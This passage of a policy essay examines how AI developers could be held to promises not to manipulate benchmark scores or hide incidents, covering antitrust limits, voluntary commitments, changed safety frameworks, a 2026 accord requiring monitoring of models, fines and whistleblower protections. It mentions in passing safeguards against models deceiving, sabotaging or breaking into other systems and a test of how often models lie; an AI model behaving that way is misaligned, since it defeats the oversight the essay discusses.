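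European competition law offers another way to encourage companies to expose collusion. When the European Commission fined banks in 2013 for colluding over the yen LIBOR and a similar European rate, UBS avoided a fine of about €2.5 billion because it had revealed the yen cartels. A comparable rule for AI could give the most lenient treatment to the first company that exposed an agreement with its rivals to hide incidents.

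### What competitors may discuss

Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other, because meetings about safety could become a cover for fixing prices or dividing up customers. Hindustan Times reported that even the exchange about copied models remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. That exchange may be legally riskier than a purely technical warning, because the stated reason for it was Chinese competition.

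SPEC's policy bans discussion at its meetings of prices and anything else that would break US antitrust law. An AI group would also have to ban discussion of launch dates and plans for unreleased products. Testing by rivals before a launch is therefore a problem, since they would learn when the model is coming and how good it is. An independent custodian could run those tests, and competitors could check the model after its release.

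If the largest developers jointly exclude a smaller one from an important leaderboard as a penalty, it may complain of an illegal boycott. SPEC admits any eligible organisation that pays its dues, and it may not charge some prospective members more than others. An AI group could go further and let people with no stake in the market decide whom to exclude.

Governments could make it easier for rival companies to check each other by stating which exchanges of information are allowed. US competition authorities did something similar for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said properly designed sharing of technical information about attacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. A statement on sharing test logs and information about AI incidents would remove a real obstacle and stop companies from using antitrust law as an excuse not to share.

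### After a mistaken accusation

Allowing rivals to challenge results makes wrongful findings more likely unless somebody checks the challenges carefully. Suppose four competitors each challenge an honest company once a year, and a committee wrongly upholds 5% of these challenges. Over five years, the company has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful finding. If a finding also requires an independent rerun, which has its own 5% chance of wrongly confirming the charge, the chance falls to about 5%.

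A company that believes it was wrongly accused may accuse its rival in return or cut off the rival's access to its models. Confidential review reduces this danger. SPEC keeps unpublished results confidential while the committee examines them, so the company can correct a mistake before customers hear of it. An AI group could also require members to keep letting each other test their models during a dispute.

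Cases should stay confidential only until they close. If the group published only the violations it had confirmed, outsiders could not tell whether its members were honest or had agreed to drop cases against one another. So it should also publish how many challenges it received, who made them, and why it rejected any of them.

### Developers outside the group

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are not members, and Anthropic has accused all three of copying its model's abilities. They are unlikely to let their accusers inspect them, and US companies would probably not want to share sensitive security information with them.

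Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, which outsiders can test without asking permission. This makes their benchmark scores easier to check than those of their American rivals. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights how many versions the developer tried first or whether it trained on the benchmark questions, so a held-out test set is still useful.

Incidents involving open-weight models are harder to record. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer has no logs of what they do with it, so its promise to report every incident would cover little. The companies that run the agents for customers would have to make that promise.

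If members follow strict rules and outsiders don't, members may lose customers to outsiders with inflated scores. SPEC addresses this through its test licence, which requires anyone who publishes a score from the software to follow the rules or label the score as an estimate, whether or not they belong to SPEC. An AI benchmark could use the same condition. Its owner might struggle to enforce a licence against a company in another country, but could mark that company's scores as unreviewed on its own leaderboard.

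## What does a developer lose if it breaks its word?

A custodian or a rival can expose a broken promise, but exposure deters a developer only if the developer then loses something. Most of the public promises that AI developers have made to governments since 2023 carry no penalty for breaking them.

### The promises of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects from outside testing to public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

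The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13.3%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Companies averaged only 34.4% on the commitment to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, for example by paying bounties, and eight scored zero. A bounty works only if people know about it, so a zero here is probably better evidence of inaction than a zero for secret security measures would be.

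The study scores public disclosure, not conduct. A company got no credit for keeping a promise if it didn't disclose that it had, and it got the point for publishing a constructive step even if it also did something that contradicted the promise. The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company might have published the same documents anyway. Wang and colleagues blame much of the trouble on vague wording and the lack of any way to monitor compliance. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what they did about each part of it.

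### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous abilities, and pause training if it could not be sure of safety. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor reported.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. One executive also argued that a company shouldn't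 bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

The old pledge also put pressure on the test results. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. In the two-developer model, attaching an expensive pause to a test result increases g, the gain from tampering with that result. A strong safety promise can therefore make a company's tests less trustworthy unless somebody else runs them.

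Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitment. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and it announced the change, which is better than quietly ignoring the old rule. But a commitment isn't credible if the company can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome.

Some of the replacement promises depend on what rivals do. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case, but only while it has a significant lead. It also promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match their precautions and delay its own work if necessary.

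These conditions address the fear of being the only company to hold back. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Suppose three careful rivals each have an independent 80% chance of providing convincing evidence. The chance that all three do so is about 51%, so Anthropic's promise to match them would not take effect almost half the time, even though everyone had behaved well.

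Promises of this kind need trustworthy records of what rivals are doing. A company's promise not to tamper with those records therefore shouldn't depend on proof that everyone else is honest, because then no company would ever have to start keeping its promise.

### Other companies' safety frameworks

Gallagher's article draws on the work of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, and describes departures by three other developers.

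xAI's framework set a limit for MASK, a test of how often a model lies. A model that lied more than half the time could not go into use. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A single score just under a limit is much weaker evidence of manipulation than the cluster of pollution readings in Gujarat, but it is a good reason to ask how many times the company ran the test.

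Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update made a model materially more capable. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the tests of the older model still applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model. If so, customers used the new model for a week while the published safety results were for its predecessor.

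OpenAI's case depended on the wording of its rules. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with a "High" level of cybersecurity risk. Its framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, in breach of Californian law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. According to Gallagher, the company said it had no robust way to measure that ability. A later Fortune article (2026) reported that, after the attack on Hugging Face in July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put the same kind of safeguard in place.

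The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its interpretations deserve some caution. But in all three cases the company both wrote the rule and decided whether it applied. A promise not to tamper would have the same weakness if each developer could decide what counted as a new model or a reportable incident.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

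Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee will receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. An auditor's task under the accord is to check a company's controls, which is different from checking its benchmark scores or incident count.

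On 3 December, officials met representatives of the companies and agreed on some dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the government's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. That report should therefore appear around the start of February.

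The dates improve on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor found anything, since none of the published terms requires a public report.

Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company lies about keeping it. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while knowing it had never hired an auditor could face a claim for deceiving its customers.

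### Penalties for a false record

Several laws already punish some kinds of false record. The table shows their position in December 2026.

| Law | False statements it covers | Possible loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and a large developer's claims to follow its own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
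| Article 101 of the EU's AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's formal requests for information | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026 |
| Federal and state consumer-protection law | Deceptive claims to customers | Court orders, repayment and, in some cases, penalties | A federal inquiry and state lawsuits are under way |
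| US securities law | False statements that matter to investors | Damages, penalties and, for deliberate fraud, prison | In force |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only part of the shared record. Concealing a high score on a bioweapons test could count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but inflating a mathematics score probably would not. The law also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

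If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, the law also requires it to describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions.

Consumer-protection law also covers ordinary benchmark claims, because a doctored score in an advertisement can mislead a buyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this law at the federal level. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but it had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

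Two weeks later, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and that the agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. Investigators could therefore compare what the companies told customers with their own records.

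The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally obtains an order, and each later breach of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a member of the White House task force on AI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. His membership is a reason not to rely on the FTC alone, though it doesn't show that he will be lenient with the companies.

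States can act separately. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court decides how many violations there were, so a false claim that reached a million customers could cost very little or an enormous amount. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, the Associated Press reported. A company that expected to lose all its gains from cheating and pay a penalty too would have much less reason to cheat.

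Investor-protection law becomes more important as developers sell shares to the public. Lying to investors about something important is already illegal in a private funding round. Once a company lists its shares, people who bought them can also sue over an important falsehood in the offering document, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A false benchmark score could count as such a falsehood if it affected what the company seemed to be worth.

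### Laws that require an audit

Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028, but SB 53 does not require them. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment and report how much outsiders were involved, but a company could apparently comply by reporting no involvement.

Two California bills from 2025 concern AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let developers gain some protection in injury lawsuits by obtaining certification from approved private bodies. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and forbidden them to knowingly misrepresent their findings. Under the state's usual timetable, neither bill could take effect before January 2027, so neither protects readers of an audit yet.

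Some members of Congress have proposed mandatory independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In March 2026, the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for independent verification. If Congress followed this recommendation, the country could lose some of its existing audit and reporting requirements.

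An audit law would stop a developer from refusing an audit, but not from choosing a lenient auditor. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the law should also require random assignment of auditors, payment from a common fund and repeat checks.

### How much a fine deters

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion. A fine of 3% would be $600 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is 0.10 × $600 million = $60 million, so it deters only tampering that would gain the company less than that.

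| Chance of detection | Largest gain that a $600 million fine deters | Largest gain that a $1 million penalty deters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | $100,000 |
| 50% | $300 million | $500,000 |
| 90% | $540 million | $900,000 |

A better score could easily be worth more than $60 million. If it increased this company's sales by 1% for a year and half of the extra revenue was profit, the gain would be $100 million. The chance of detection would then have to be at least 17% to deter manipulation.

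The calculation also assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine immediately and never punishes an honest company. If an honest company has a 5% chance of being fined by mistake, the deterrent falls from $60 million to $30 million, because it depends on how much more likely a company is to be fined if it cheats than if it is honest. If the fine comes after five years and the company discounts the future by 10% a year, the $60 million deterrent falls to about $35 million.

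SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is far smaller. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The legislature originally considered a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, but with a 10% chance of detection, even that would have deterred only manipulation worth up to $1 million to the developer. Fines for several violations would add up, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit might matter more to the company than the money. But the fine alone is too low to stop a large developer from manipulating an important result.

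### Customers and reputation

A company caught tampering may also lose business. If the developer in the example lost 5% of its sales for a year, and half of that revenue would have been profit, it would lose $500 million in profit. With the fine, getting caught would cost it $1.1 billion. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would rise from $60 million to $110 million.

It is uncertain whether customers would leave a developer that broke its word. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. After the fraud came to light in 2015, the legal consequences hurt the company much more than its customers' reaction did. Fines, repairs and compensation cost it more than €30 billion, yet in 2016 it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in the world.

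AI customers can switch suppliers more quickly than car owners can, because many software products need only modest changes to call another company's model. But a customer will hesitate to leave if the dishonest company really has the best model, or if the alternatives seem no more honest. Reputation is probably a stronger deterrent for a developer that sells itself as the careful choice than for one that competes mainly on price.

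Government customers can penalize a false record more heavily than most customers can. A company that knowingly uses one to get paid under a US federal contract can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A developer that sold a model to an agency using a doctored safety test could therefore lose much more than it would under SB 53. The falsehood would have to matter to the payment, so agencies should write the promised test results into their contracts.

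### Employees who report tampering

All these penalties depend on someone detecting the tampering, and an employee is often best placed to do so. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or any violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

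An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps the employee considerably, because employees rarely have access to the company's reasons. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the reporter monthly updates.

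But SB 53 does not protect someone who takes the same information to a journalist or an outside evaluator. A researcher who told METR about a hidden bioweapons test would have to rely on other laws or on METR's agreement with the company. SB 53 might also not cover an engineer who reported a doctored mathematics score, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law, including consumer-protection law, to the authorities. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protection before passing it, even though they may also see the evidence.

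Other laws fill some of the gaps. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. In the United States, someone who gives the securities regulator original information about fraud can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. People who expose fraud against the federal government can also receive a share of the money recovered. A reward this large could make up for a lost career, which a right to sue for wrongful dismissal may not.

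Companies can strengthen these protections themselves. In its current policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop present or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It must also show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. If each of 200 employees had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing a misleading public version, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It gave a plausible security reason for narrowing this safeguard.

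The protections work only if employees believe in them. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the accusation, but prospective whistleblowers have to decide whether to speak up before one does.

### Would stricter laws make companies disclose less?

A penalty for false statements may lead a company to say less, because it can't be penalized for a statement it never made. Its lawyers might replace a precise safety promise with a vague one, or advise against publishing a worrying result that the law doesn't require it to disclose.

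SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, which gives every developer a reason to write an undemanding one. Anthropic may have done this already. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate compliance framework. Gallagher finds this much thinner than the voluntary policy and concludes that Anthropic wrote it to be easy to satisfy. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks. Whatever the motive, the more detailed promises are in the voluntary policy, which the law does not enforce.

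This is a good objection to penalising only false statements, but a weaker one to a law that also specifies what companies must publish, because silence would then be a violation too. SB 53 does this in part by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. The maximum penalty for failing to publish is the same as for a misleading statement. The good-faith exemption also means that a company has little to fear from honestly reporting a result that later turns out to be wrong.

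The remaining difficulty is who decides what a complete report contains. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules but does not want the companies to write them either. She points to American accounting, where an independent expert body writes the standards under the oversight of a federal regulator. A similar body for AI could require developers to publish every test run, the exact model version and the number of incidents they found, and could revise these requirements each year. A developer would then have much less room to protect itself by being vague.
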